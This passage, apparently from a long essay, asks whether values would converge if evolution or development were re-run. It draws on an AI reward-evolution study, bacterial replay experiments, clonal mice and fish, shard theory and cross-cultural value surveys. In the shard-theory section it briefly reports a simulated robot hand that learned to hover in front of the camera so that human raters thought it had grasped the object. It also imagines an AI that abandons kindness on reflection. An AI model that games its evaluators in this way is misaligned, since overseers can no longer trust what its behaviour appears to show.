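where f_i and f_j are two profiles. The distance is 0 when the profiles are proportional and 1 when each policy scores zero wherever the other scores above it. For example, the profiles (1, 0.8) and (0.9, 1) are only about 0.013 apart.

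A pair survives if, under its own reward, its policy outperforms every other policy and random actions. One language model, the Planner, then uses the matrix to select parents and suggest changes, and another, the Mutator, writes the new reward functions. Bolouri and colleagues compared Habitats with two simpler versions. Direct Mutation has no Planner, and Independent Generation has no Planner and writes each new reward without using parents.

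Each method ran with three seeds in each of four environments. One was a card game with no built-in aim, in which an agent draws cards and arranges them in three slots. The other three simulated a pole on a cart, a one-legged hopper and a running cheetah. In the table, specialist quality is the average rescaled score of policies on their own rewards. The last column comes from ten card tasks that were not used during evolution. A controller spent 10,000 practice episodes learning to switch between 15 evolved policies, then competed with a policy trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. Ties count as half a win.

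| Method | Final specialist quality | Final behavioural diversity | Win rate on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitats | 0.85 | 0.38 | 62% |
| Direct Mutation | 0.82 | 0.22 | 53% |
| Independent Generation | 0.75 | 0.16 | 47% |

Habitats had the highest final diversity in all four environments. Its cheetahs included one that galloped backwards, one that crawled on its belly and one that jumped on the spot. With only three seeds, some of the differences are uncertain. In the card game, final diversity averaged 0.67 for Habitats and 0.39 for Direct Mutation, but the standard deviations across seeds were 0.20 and 0.27.

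This diversity is weak evidence about whether similar pressures produce different values, because Habitats selects for diversity. The survival rule removes any reward function whose own policy is not the best at earning that reward, so near-duplicates tend to eliminate each other. The Planner's instructions call for more exploration when quality is high and diversity is low, and the Mutator's instructions forbid it to repeat earlier reward functions. Each policy's success is also measured by its own reward, so there is no common measure of fitness on which two policies could be equal. The rules of each environment stay fixed and every episode starts afresh, so no agent leaves a changed world to its successors.

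The comparison is also within a single run. Bolouri and colleagues caution that their diversity measure describes the structure of one population, since the rewards used to measure each population's members come from that same population. They did not test one seed's policies under another's rewards, and their rescaling would not suit that test because it can exaggerate small differences. Suppose two policies score 100 and 99 under the first reward and 99 and 100 under the second. The rescaled profiles are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are as far apart as profiles can be. If random actions earn 0, however, the cross-utility score is 0.99 in both directions. Bolouri and colleagues did measure a random policy's returns under every reward, so anyone with their raw matrices could calculate such scores.

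The three card-game runs they describe suggest what a comparison between runs might find. In the first run, a policy trained on a puzzle about products and evenly spaced numbers took over. It outperformed the specialists on four other rewards, and diversity fell until new rewards restored it. A similar takeover came later in the second run, while the third had no marked takeover. Yet several objectives appeared in more than one run under the same names. The first and third runs both produced one that rewards three different even cards and another that rewards a descending sequence in which each card is divisible by the next. One likely reason for the overlap is that the same language model wrote the rewards in all three runs, working from the same description of the game.

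The takeover also shows how a cross-utility score can exceed 1. A policy trained for something else scored higher on those four rewards than the policies trained to earn them. Similarly, a less capable population might prefer a more capable population's world to its own even if their values differed, so a test of values has to separate what a population wants from how good it is at getting it.

### A proposed experiment

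The test below is a proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. It would use a toy world, a grid with several kinds of food where agents can plant, clear land and build walls. Each agent would inherit an action network and an evaluator, as in Ackley and Littman's simulation, and its fitness would be its number of surviving offspring. The designer would not reward any particular use of the land.

The experimenter would start with four founding populations and run each ten times with different chance events. The forty runs form 780 pairs, 180 with the same founding population and 600 with different ones. Disagreement between runs with the same founding population can come only from chance events, and any additional disagreement between runs with different ones comes from initial conditions. Each run belongs to 39 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and estimates of uncertainty should treat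 the run as the unit.

She would also save the complete state of each run every 100 generations and restart copies from these checkpoints with new chance events, much as biologists revive frozen ancestors. If copies restarted from generation 100 disagree as much as separate runs do, while those restarted from generation 300 agree, the events that decided the outcome happened between those generations.

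To test for feedback between agents and their surroundings, the experimenter would repeat the runs without letting agents change the map. Instead, every population would live through the same sequence of maps, recorded in one of the feedback runs. Restoring the original map in every generation would be a worse control because it would remove change as well as feedback, and a population in a constant world faces different pressures from one in a changing world. The experimenter would need to repeat the test with several recordings in case one was unusual.

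Fitness also has to be measured on a common test, because a mediocre forager in a rich world may leave more offspring than an excellent one in a poor world. The experimenter would place samples from both runs on the same standard map and count their offspring. Two runs would count as equally fit if the difference between their samples was no larger than the typical difference between two samples from the same run. She should still publish the scores of pairs that were not equally fit, because discarding them could hide a link between fitness and values.

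The judges would rate both the world each run's population left behind and the world its values would make with more power. To produce the second world, the experimenter would give the population's evaluator to a planning program, along with more resources and some actions the agents never had, such as manufacturing a food that is sweet but has no calories. Every run would get the same planner, so differences in skill would not affect the second world. A strong planner might find strange arrangements that the evaluator happens to rate highly, so the experimenter should repeat this step with planners of different strengths.

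### An asymmetric pair

Suppose the experiment produces two equally fit runs whose judges give these ratings.

| Judges | Baseline | Own world | Other run's world | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 20 | 80 | 26 | (26 − 20)/(80 − 20) = 0.10 |
| Run 2 | 5 | 45 | 33 | (33 − 5)/(45 − 5) = 0.70 |

Run 1's agents rate run 2's world barely above the baseline, while run 2's agents get 70% of what they could hope for from run 1's world. An average of 40% would describe neither population. One possible cause of the difference is that run 1's agents value many things, including the one thing run 2's agents care about.

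The lower score, 0.10, is also less reliable. If each rating has a standard error of 3, the score has a standard error of about 0.07, which makes it barely distinguishable from zero. It also depends on the baseline. If the experimenter had chosen a more pleasant baseline that run 1's agents rate 30, the score would be (26 − 30)/(80 − 30), or −0.08. She should therefore fix the baseline in advance, perhaps as the same map left without agents for the same length of time, and repeat the calculation with a world made by agents that act at random.

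She can't tell much from either score until she knows how far agents from the same run approve of each other's worlds. She could split each final population into two halves, let each half make a world on its own, and apply the formula to the halves. Suppose the average score is 0.90 in run 1 and 0.72 in run 2. Run 1's agents then approve of run 2's world far less than of a world made by the other half of their own population, so most of their disapproval comes from a difference between the runs. Run 2's agents approve of run 1's world almost as much as of one made by the other half of their own population, so nearly all the disapproval in their score of 0.70 comes from disagreement among themselves.

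### What the results could settle

The sceptic's three conjectures predict different results.

| Conjecture | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Many value sets lead to similar fitness | Evaluators from equally fit runs disagree about new situations much more than evaluators from one run do | Evaluators agree as well between runs as within them |
| The best world by one value set can be nearly worthless by another | Scores for planned worlds are near 0 between equally fit runs and near 1 within runs | Scores between runs are close to those within runs |
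| Small differences compound | Scores between runs fall further over the generations when agents' changes persist than when the maps are recordings | Scores fall no further, or rise |

If judges approved of the worlds that other runs actually made but not the ones those runs would have planned, the runs' values would differ in ways that appear only when agents have the power to shape their world. Judges might instead reject the world another run made but approve of the one it would have planned. This could happen if both populations wanted the same things but one, stuck in something like a prisoner's dilemma, had made a world that even its own members disliked.

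A clear positive result would prove that values can diverge in this way under identical pressures. A negative result would be weaker evidence, because agents that can sense only a few kinds of food have few ways to disagree. The share of runs that diverged would depend on the founding populations and the size of the chance events, both chosen by the designer, so it could not be used as an estimate for human evolution. Toy agents of this kind also do not reflect on their values, so the experiment could not show whether reflection would make the values of two runs converge again.

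No number of runs can establish whose approval ought to count, either. A score of 0.10 measures how run 1's agents rate run 2's world. That world's own inhabitants may be delighted with it, and whether it is a bad world is an ethical question.

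## Replaying evolution and development in living organisms

Biologists can re-run evolution on a small scale, and they began doing so to settle an argument about the history of life. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to some distant moment, erasing everything since, and replaying it. He doubted that anything like *Homo sapiens* would evolve again, even in a million replays, and regretted that nobody could perform the experiment.

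Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018) point out in *Contingency and determinism in evolution* that Gould described the replay inconsistently. In one passage, the replay starts from exactly the same conditions, so only later chance events can change the outcome. In others, he changes a small detail of the initial conditions.

Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same fossils. He was impressed by convergent evolution, in which lineages independently evolve similar features, and argued that life reaches a small number of outcomes by many different routes. In *Evolution* (2010), he gave the example of the rotary motor that drives a microbe's tail, which evolved separately in bacteria and in archaea, an ancient group of similar-looking cells. He thought the best approximation to a real replay was colonies of bacteria, which breed fast and survive freezing.

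Replaying evolution in bacteria shows what happens to traits that selection affects strongly and to traits it barely affects. Bacteria have no values, so these replays cannot measure whether values converge, but a value that made little difference to survival would presumably behave like the second kind of trait.

### Adaptation, chance and history

In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single clone. Every day since then, researchers have moved a hundredth of each population into fresh liquid containing a little glucose. Every 500 generations they freeze samples, which they can revive.

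After 2,000 generations, Michael Travisano, Lenski and colleagues took one clone from each population and used it to found three new ones. They let all 36 new populations evolve for 1,000 generations on maltose, a different sugar, and published the results in 1995 as *Experimental Tests of the Roles of Adaptation, Chance, and History in Evolution*. They defined adaptation as the change in the average of all the populations, history as the variation between populations founded by different clones, and chance as the variation between populations founded by the same clone.

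Here is an invented example with three clones and two populations from each.

| Founding clone | Fitness at start | Fitness at end | Cell size at start | Cell size at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 1.38 and 1.42 | 1.0 | 1.0 and 1.2 |
| B | 1.00 | 1.39 and 1.41 | 1.5 | 1.3 and 1.7 |
| C | 1.30 | 1.40 and 1.44 | 2.0 | 1.9 and 2.1 |

Average fitness rises by about 0.41, while the gap between clones A and C shrinks from 0.60 to 0.02, so adaptation has almost removed the effect of their different histories on fitness. Average cell size hardly changes, and the gap in size between A and C shrinks only from 1.0 to 0.9. The two populations from clone B, which started identical, end up 0.4 apart by chance.

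The real bacteria followed roughly this pattern. The 12 clones at first differed greatly in how well they grew on maltose, but their descendants quickly reached similar fitness. Cell size correlated only weakly with fitness and depended more on history and chance.

The strength of selection explains much of the contrast. If selection removes 1% of the difference between two populations in each generation, only about 0.004% of the difference remains after 1,000 generations. If it removes 0.01% per generation, about 90% remains. Fitness also combines the effects of many traits. The LTEE, the website of Lenski's long-term experiment, gives this as a reason not to be too surprised that the populations match in fitness. One population might absorb sugar faster while another starts dividing sooner after each transfer, and the two could end up equally fit.

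### Similar fitness in one flask

By the time Blount and colleagues wrote their review, Lenski's 12 populations had evolved on glucose for more than 65,000 generations. All had become much fitter than their ancestor, with faster growth and larger cells, so selection does sometimes affect cell size. Mutations had accumulated in many of the same genes, though rarely at the same position within a gene. Half the populations had evolved much higher mutation rates.

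Most of the populations had very similar fitness in their usual flasks, though small differences persisted. Their fitness varied considerably on other nutrients and under other conditions. This is underspecification in a living organism, since only growth on glucose affected survival.

The largest difference between the populations involved citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid all along. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present, but one population evolved the ability after about 31,000 generations. Citrate gave it a lot of extra food, yet none of the other 11 populations had evolved the ability after more than twice as long.

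Citrate use could have evolved through a single, extremely rare mutation that might have occurred in any population at any time, or it could have required earlier mutations. Replays could distinguish between these explanations because, if earlier mutations were required, a population that already had them should be more likely to evolve citrate use again. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) revived clones from 16 points in the population's history and replayed its evolution thousands of times. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, they reported no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones that lived in the first 15,000 generations. The ability evolved again only in replays that started from generation 20,000 or later, and only in some of those.

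The order of events seems to have mattered for the evolution of citrate use. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) asked in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* why it took so long. A mutation enabling citrate use would have helped the ancestor slightly, but in the early generations other mutations improved growth on glucose so much that a rare citrate user could not compete. Adaptation to glucose then made citrate use harmful. Later mutations made it slightly helpful again, when big improvements on glucose had become scarce, so the citrate users survived long enough to improve.

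Once the cells had improved, the number of cells in their flask rose several-fold and their waste products built up. This changed the conditions that selected their descendants, as in the models of niche construction.

In two other replay experiments, later evolution depended on differences that current fitness did not reveal. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage eventually displaced a rival that had once been fitter. When researchers revived early clones of both and let them evolve again, clones from the lineage that had won tended to win again, because an interaction between two of their genes made large improvements more likely. In the other experiment, a virus that infects *E. coli* could evolve a new way into the cell only if the bacteria evolving alongside it had acquired certain mutations, so chance mutations in the bacteria could change how the virus evolved.

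### Where history leaves a mark

Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species, including bacteria, viruses, yeast and more complex organisms. Thirty-five studies ran identical populations side by side, 5 restarted populations from stored samples and 14 moved populations with different histories into the same environment, with some studies doing more than one of these. Blount and colleagues did not attempt a formal meta-analysis because the experiments differed too much, but separate runs generally matched best in fitness and less well in physical traits and genes. In one exception, five populations of algae grown under raised carbon dioxide evolved two starkly different responses.

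Biologists often explain such results with an adaptive landscape, an imaginary map on which each location is a combination of genes and the height is its fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill. If there is a single peak, every run should eventually reach it, but if there are several, the starting point and the order of mutations can determine which one a population climbs. Blount and colleagues warn that this explanation risks being circular, because researchers usually infer the shape of the map from the same outcomes they use it to explain.

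History is also harder to erase when populations have been apart for longer or have lived in more different places. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) separated the effects of old and recent history in *E. coli*. The experiment used four wild strains, each in an unaltered version and three versions with a single beneficial mutation added. Three populations of each version evolved in each of four environments for 2,000 generations, for a total of 192 populations. Both the wild strain and the added mutation affected how much fitness changed, but only the mutation's effect was predictable. *Historical contingency limits adaptive diversification in a spatially structured environment* (Patton, Meraz and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in the same species, history can also restrict how far a population diversifies.

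The record in nature is harder to interpret. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both extract grubs from wood. Woodpeckers use a hammering beak and a long tongue, while the aye-aye uses chiselling teeth and a long, flexible finger. This could count as convergence on the same way of life or as divergence in anatomy. Biologists also more readily notice sabre-toothed predators, which evolved several times, than lineages that faced the same conditions and never evolved sabre teeth, so nobody knows the rate of convergence. Evolution in New Zealand, which had no native land mammals apart from bats, produced flightless parrots, giant snails and a bat that forages on the ground.

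Closely related lineages seem to converge more often than distant ones, perhaps because they share genes and ways of developing. This suggests that a second run of human evolution would be more likely to resemble the first if it started from our recent ancestors than from the first mammals. The resemblance would be in traits that selection acts on, and this evidence doesn't establish whether it would extend to what people care about.

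### Digital organisms

Digital organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Programs that perform certain calculations earn extra processing time, much as a cell gains energy from a useful chemical reaction. Researchers can use digital organisms to repeat evolution with complete control over the conditions.

Wagenaar and Adami, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution* (2004), moved populations of evolved computer programs into environments that rewarded different calculations. Adaptation was most important when the new environment differed greatly from the old one. When the two were similar, adaptation was slower and history mattered more. In both cases the programs quickly lost the ability to perform calculations that no longer earned a reward. But populations that had evolved few such abilities in their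 first environment failed to acquire them in the second.

Jason Bundy studied a similar question in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, work for his doctoral thesis (Bundy 2021). He and his colleagues evolved ten populations of computer programs from one ancestor, then replayed evolution in two new environments from an early, a middle and a late point in each population's history. Program length depended mostly on history and chance, as cell size did in the bacteria. Fitness also depended on adaptation. Where the new environment overlapped with the old one, history contributed as much as adaptation to the fitness of the populations with the longest history. Where the two environments favoured different traits, a long history did not hinder adaptation.

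A population can also settle early into one of two strategies. *Bifurcation into functional niches in adaptation*, by White and Adami, describes 501 populations that evolved in identical environments. Some evolved short programs that copied themselves quickly, and others evolved complex programs that copied themselves slowly but performed more of the rewarded calculations. The split came early in a run and was permanent, as expected from alternative stable states. The two kinds of population also ended up with different fitness, so the strategies were not equally successful.

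### Identical mice in the same enclosure

Individual development is easier to repeat in animals than in people, because inbred mice are almost genetically identical. For *Emergence of Individuality in Genetically Identical Mice* (2013), Julia Freund and colleagues put 40 of them in one large enclosure with plenty to explore and tracked them for three months with radio tags. They measured how evenly each mouse spread its time around the enclosure with a quantity called roaming entropy. If there are k antennas and a mouse spends a share p of its time near each one, its roaming entropy is

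−Σ p log p / log k

where the sum runs over the antennas. A mouse that never leaves one place scores 0 and a mouse that divides its time equally between all of them scores 1. With four antennas, a mouse that spends 70% of its time near one and 10% near each of the others scores about 0.68.

The mice became more different from one another as they grew older. Those that roamed more widely also grew more new neurons in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. According to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?* (2022), roaming explained 20% of the variation in this growth, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.45. The review leaves open whether the new neurons caused any of the differences in behaviour.

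*Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment* (2018) found that an enriched enclosure increased the differences between female mice in some traits but not others. The enclosure was the same for every mouse, but each moved through it differently. The paper proposes that behaviour changes the brain, which changes later behaviour, so that small initial differences reinforce themselves.

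A later study, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* (2023), tracked 38 female mice for 12 weeks and again found growing differences in roaming. Fifteen mice explored about as much at the end as at the beginning, and another 15 explored less and less. The researchers formed these groups by the slope of each mouse's roaming scores and left out eight mice that fell in between or explored more over time, so the split is not evidence of two natural types.

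Growing differences are also weaker evidence of self-reinforcement than they appear, because the mice would drift apart even if each one's habits changed only by small, independent random steps. The two processes would produce different patterns in individual mice's scores. Under pure drift from identical starts, the correlation between a mouse's score after 21 nights and its score after 84 nights would be only √(21/84) = 0.5. If feedback merely magnified differences present at the start, the correlation would be close to 1.

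Comparing animals that face stronger and weaker feedback gives a better test. The biologists Matthew Zipple and Michael Sheehan and their colleagues did this in *Competitive social feedback amplifies the role of early life contingency* (2025). They released genetically identical mice into outdoor enclosures, where males compete fiercely for territory and females do not. According to the public radio station WHCP (2025), the study followed about a hundred mice for 46 days, in groups of about 26 with identical patches of resources. A male that happens to win a fight over food can grow bigger than his twin, which helps him win the next fight. The males soon separated into those with access to resources and those without, while the females remained much more alike.

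This is good evidence that competition can amplify early luck, though males and females differ in other ways besides how much they compete. But it is poor evidence about values, because a male that lost his early fights may want a territory just as much as a male that has one.

The differences that develop in a group don't have to be permanent. In *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* (2018), 18 identical mice living in a shared habitat gradually diverged in where they spent their time and how much of it they spent alone. When the researchers changed which mice lived together, the animals' behaviour soon adjusted to their new companions, which suggests that early luck had not permanently fixed their habits.

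Early luck may come from maternal care as well as from rivals. A 2026 study, *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring*, found that natural differences in maternal care were associated with differences in behaviour and in new neurons among genetically similar pups. Pups whose mothers gave less care also varied more among themselves. The researchers suggested that these pups may leave the nest more often because their mothers are away more, and so have more varied experiences.

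### Clonal fish reared alone

Researchers can exclude both rivals and parents from the experiment by using the Amazon molly, an all-female fish whose offspring are clones of their mother. Mollies bear live young and do not care for them, so a researcher can move each fish to its own tank on the day it is born.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, found substantial and consistent differences in behaviour among genetically identical fish raised in near-identical conditions, though they had expected the fish to behave much alike. They also found that fish with more social experience varied no more than fish with less, though they had expected social experience to increase the differences.

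In *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish* (2022), Laskowski and colleagues tracked isolated mollies for their first ten weeks. The fish already behaved differently from one another on the first day. Their behaviour that day predicted their behaviour ten weeks later, and the differences gradually became stronger. Such differences can also matter for fitness. In *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* (2023), fish that differed in how they fed early in life later differed in growth and in the size of their offspring.

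In the largest of these studies, *Born This Way* (2026), Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues filmed 107 young mollies from 13 mothers for 12 hours a day over their first 28 days of life, recording each fish's position every second. About half lived in water that had passed through the tank of a predatory cichlid, which was fed a molly twice a week. The smell of the cichlid and the eaten mollies warned the young fish of danger. The researchers then worked out how much of the variation in two behaviours came from each source.

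| Source of variation | Swimming speed | Time near a refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between mothers' broods | 66% | 2% |
| Differences between individuals | 6% | 27% |
| Changes within an individual | 28% | 71% |

Sisters swam at similar speeds, even though their mother's speed did not predict theirs. She may have affected them through the nutrients or hormones she supplied before birth. Sisters also spent their first hours in the same breeding tank, which may explain some of the similarity. With only 13 mothers, the 66% estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 37% to 89%. Which mother a fish had made almost no difference to how much time it spent near the refuge.

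Predator cues made the fish swim somewhat more slowly and stay closer to the refuge on average, but the fish differed from one another as much with the cues as without them.

In both groups, the fish became more individual as measured by repeatability, the share of total variation that comes from lasting differences between individuals. For time near the refuge, repeatability started low and passed 0.5 by the end of the month. But repeatability can rise without the animals becoming more different from one another. If the variance between individuals stays at 1 while the variance within them falls from 4 to 1, repeatability rises from 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2, to 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, only because each fish has become more consistent. A change like this explains at least part of the result, since each fish's use of the refuge became much steadier after the first week.

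The repeatability of swimming speed stayed below 0.2 until after the third week, whereas Laskowski and colleagues had found values above 0.4 throughout the first month. Gallagher and colleagues think the results probably differ because their study had more mothers, which let them separate differences between broods from differences between individuals. If so, some of the variation attributed to individuals in the earlier study was variation between broods.

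Gallagher and colleagues concluded that individuality begins before birth. The 2022 result supports this more directly than their own result does, because its fish differed on the day they were born, before their choices had much time to affect them. Winning or losing fights also cannot explain differences between isolated fish. So early variation is enough to make genetically identical animals differ, and competition can increase the differences, at least among male mice.

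Even an isolated fish gets feedback from its own behavior. If it happens to hide on its first day, it may learn that nothing bad happens near the refuge and hide again. An experimenter could test for this by pairing fish so that one fish's movements determined when both received food or a fright. The passive partner would have the same experiences without controlling them. If the active fish came to behave more differently from one another over the weeks and their partners did not, the active fish's own choices would be responsible.

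Even then, swimming speed and hiding are at most dispositions. Two sisters may want food and safety equally and differ only in how dangerous they expect open water to be. To find a difference in what they want, a researcher would have to give both the same experience of the danger, then put food at various distances from the refuge and record how far each swam to reach it.

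## What the diversity of human values shows

Nobody can found forty human populations from one stock, but people, unlike bacteria and fish, can say what they care about. Researchers have collected answers from hundreds of thousands of people. Whether those answers bear on re-runs depends on which process the human case illustrates.

The optimist agreed with the sceptic that a second run of evolution would probably miss human values. He was more interested in how the brain's reward circuits lead a person to care about particular things, a process that happens again in every childhood. He added that the plan was to understand that process in people and reproduce the part that mattered, and that nobody was proposing to evolve AI systems and hope for the best.

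The sceptic still wanted to know how fragile the step is in humans, which parts of it engineers could leave out, and how they would know.

### From rewards to values

The optimist was relying on shard theory, which Quintin Pope developed with Alex Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. According to this theory, genes build a crude set of reward circuits and a brain that learns most of what it knows from scratch. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) gives the example of a person whose reward circuits become active when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After this happens many times, thinking of friends makes the person favor plans that involve them. Pope and Turner call such a learned influence a shard, and they think human values consist of shards.

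When several shards are active at once, each steers the person toward plans that its history of reward favours, and the person's choice is a compromise. Shards also tend to preserve themselves. Someone who likes her friends arranges to see them, and so keeps having the experiences that made her like them. This feedback could give early differences between two childhoods lasting effects. Pope and Turner still expect many human tendencies to arise in nearly everyone, because people learn in similar ways from similar surroundings. Both could be true if almost everyone comes to value friends but which friends they value depends on chance.

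According to the theory, genes can do only a limited amount directly. The idea of death doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain, so genes cannot easily wire a fear to it. One critic objected that political attitudes are heritable, although no gene stands for a political party. Defenders replied that mathematical skill is probably heritable in the same indirect way, through genes that affect how parts of the brain are first connected or how well they learn. That is a fair answer, but it means engineers would have to copy these features of the brain as well as its rewards.

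A thought experiment about a child with a dog's brain supports a similar point. The child would come to like different foods because a dog's reward circuits respond to different tastes and smells. Even if her reward circuits were human, she would probably never learn to read, and so would never come to value reading.

Other critics pointed out that people learn to cooperate among others of roughly equal power, who reward and punish them. Defenders answered that the rewards are what teach cooperation, and that engineers control an AI system's rewards completely. But rewards can reinforce the wrong behavior when the judge giving them is mistaken. When people trained a simulated robot hand to pick up an object by rating videos of its attempts, it learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only seemed to be grasping the object. Children also deceive the people who judge their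 behavior, but those people have long practice at catching them.

The optimist's case therefore depends on two claims, that similar rewards lead to similar values despite differences in luck and surroundings, and that engineers can identify and rebuild whatever makes this happen. Evidence about people can support only the first claim, because even complete agreement among humans might depend on some feature of the human brain that nobody has noticed.

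### Was kindness an accident?

Another sceptical argument is against the hope that young minds will usually grow up kind if they live among others who reward kindness and punish selfishness. People who hold this hope point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population. They argue that people are good at spotting cheats, and that caring about others in a way those others can verify seems to benefit those who do it.

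The critic replied that kindness survived because it led to more children, presumably by helping people form alliances, and that other traits could have had the same effect. A reputation for honesty might have been enough, or a mind so easy to read that others could see when to trust it. Even creatures that solve the problem of trust by adopting some of each other's goals could differ in how many goals they adopt, how soon they lose patience, and which kinds of cheating offend them.

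Empathy could depend on a quirk of the brain. People may understand others with the same machinery they use to understand themselves, which would explain why imagining someone else's pain can hurt. A mind with separate machinery for the two tasks might never develop empathy, even with the same training.

The critic also expected reflection to magnify small differences. Someone who enjoys sneering at opponents but has slight doubts about it may stop after enough thought, even though the pleasure was stronger than the doubts. An AI system might notice that it is kind only to people in front of its camera. It could resolve the inconsistency by extending its kindness to everyone or by giving up kindness altogether.

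The rarity of sociopaths is weak evidence against this argument. It suggests that kindness can compete with one alternative in societies where most people are already kind. It isn't evidence about creatures that are scrupulously honest but indifferent to each other, because no such population exists. However, for a re-run of human evolution to produce the critic's alternatives, they would have to be reachable from its starting point, not just conceivable. Our primate ancestors already cared for their young, and evolution tends to reuse existing traits. The argument is therefore stronger when applied to AI systems, which start from something quite different, than to a second run of recent human evolution.

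Comparing human societies can partly test whether re-running value formation would give the same values. If people raised under very different customs come to hold the same values, people raised under the same customs presumably would too, so agreement between societies is evidence of convergence. Disagreement is weaker evidence against convergence, because the difference in customs could explain it.

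### Ten values in 63 nations

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, looked for agreement between cultures, whereas most cross-cultural research on values looks for differences. Respondents rated 56 or 57 items, such as honesty, wealth and pleasure, as guiding principles in their own lives, from −1 (opposed to their principles) to 7 (of supreme importance). Schwartz and Bardi grouped most of the items into ten types of value.

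"Value Hierarchies Across Cultures" drew mainly on representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, each with between 170 and 3,120 people. It checked the results against about 14,000 school teachers from 56 nations and 19,000 college students from 54. In all three sets, benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) had the highest average rating. Self-direction (independent thought and action) and universalism (concern for everyone) came next, and power came last.

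Schwartz and Bardi correlated each sample's ratings of the ten value types with the average ratings from the other samples in its set. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for the teachers and 0.91 for the students.

The black African samples fitted less well, with mean correlations of 0.80 for teachers and 0.73 for students. Their average respondent put conformity first and gave unusually little weight to self-direction, as students in Fiji and the Philippines also did. Unreliable answers probably explain some of this, since respondents in several of these samples did not clearly distinguish all the value types. Schwartz and Bardi also suggested that large households, with more than ten people on average and little privacy, need conformity to function. If so, different pressures produced different values, and we can learn little from this exception about whether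 re-running value formation would give the same values.

Contact between societies could have produced the agreement. If neighbours had copied each other, nations should resemble their own region more than the world as a whole. Outside Africa, the correlations within regions were only 0.01 higher on average. This test can detect borrowing between neighbours, but not values that empires, schools or world religions spread everywhere, and schools have reached teachers and students more than most people.

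Schwartz and Bardi's own explanation was that every society needs its members to cooperate with the people close to them, work and solve problems, and satisfy some of their own desires. Benevolence supports cooperation, while the pursuit of power often undermines it. If this is right, a second run that again produced humans living in groups should produce a similar ranking. The sceptic was not reassured. He argued that people tend to think well of whatever keeps their society going, so if circumstances came to favour uniformity, people would learn to like it. The proposed link between crowded households and conformity is an example of this.

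Highly correlated ratings can still differ. The teachers' and students' average ratings correlate at 0.93 but differ significantly on eight of the ten value types. American students rated universalism 1.7 standard deviations below the average for student samples, and teachers in Singapore rated self-direction 1.5 standard deviations below the average for teachers.

Such correlations also don't determine a cross-utility score. Suppose two nations weight three goods at 5, 4 and 3 and at 4, 5 and 3. These weights have a correlation of 0.5. If the value of each good grows with the square root of its amount, each nation would give the other's ideal world a score of 0.98, with an empty world as the baseline. If value is proportional to amount, each nation would put all its resources into its favourite good, and the score would be 0.80. Two nations with identical ratings could score even lower if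 each wanted all the resources for its own people.

### Seven kinds of cooperation

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will consider seven kinds of behaviour morally good. The paper uses anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, including hunter-gatherers and peoples who had never answered a questionnaire, rather than surveys, which record what people say about abstract words.

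Two of the researchers read 3,460 paragraphs and noted whether each described any of the seven as good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the relevant paragraphs, and the three settled their disagreements. Of the 962 moral judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception concerned the Chuuk of the Pacific, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid. Other passages about the Chuuk praised respect for property.

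Curry and colleagues did not calculate the last column of the table. It gives the largest share of all societies that could disapprove of the behaviour and still have a one-in-twenty chance of all being missed by a random sample of this size.

| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Share that could still disapprove |
|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 5% |
| Helping family | 47 | 6% |
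| Helping one's group | 44 | 7% |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 7% |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 8% |
| Being brave | 32 | 9% |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 28% |

Coders also agreed poorly at first about which passages concerned the division of disputed resources, so the case for that behaviour is much weaker than for the other six. The coding was also generous, since a passage that merely mentioned "property rights" counted as approval of respecting property.

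Curry and colleagues recorded whether a society approved of each of seven behaviours, but not how much. They had the impression that societies ranked the behaviours differently, for example in whether family came before group and whether people insisted on revenge or gave it up to keep the peace. Two runs could therefore produce approval of the same seven behaviours but very different decisions when two of those behaviours conflicted.

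The psychologist Paul Bloom, in a published comment on the study, added that morality covers more than cooperation. People everywhere have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, and he doubted that a theory of cooperation could explain them. If these views grew from accidents, such as disgust that originally protected people from disease, a second run might differ most in these views. But Bloom also thought that any community would consider it wrong to hit a stranger in the face, so values outside the seven may converge too.

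All 60 societies belong to a species that lives in families and raises helpless children. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people reared under the same conditions as hive-bees. He thought unmarried women would consider it a sacred duty to kill their brothers, and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. The example illustrates how much values might change under different pressures. But these imagined people might reach the same morality on every run, and the example gives no reason to think that a second run under human conditions would produce different values.

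### Countries that moved apart

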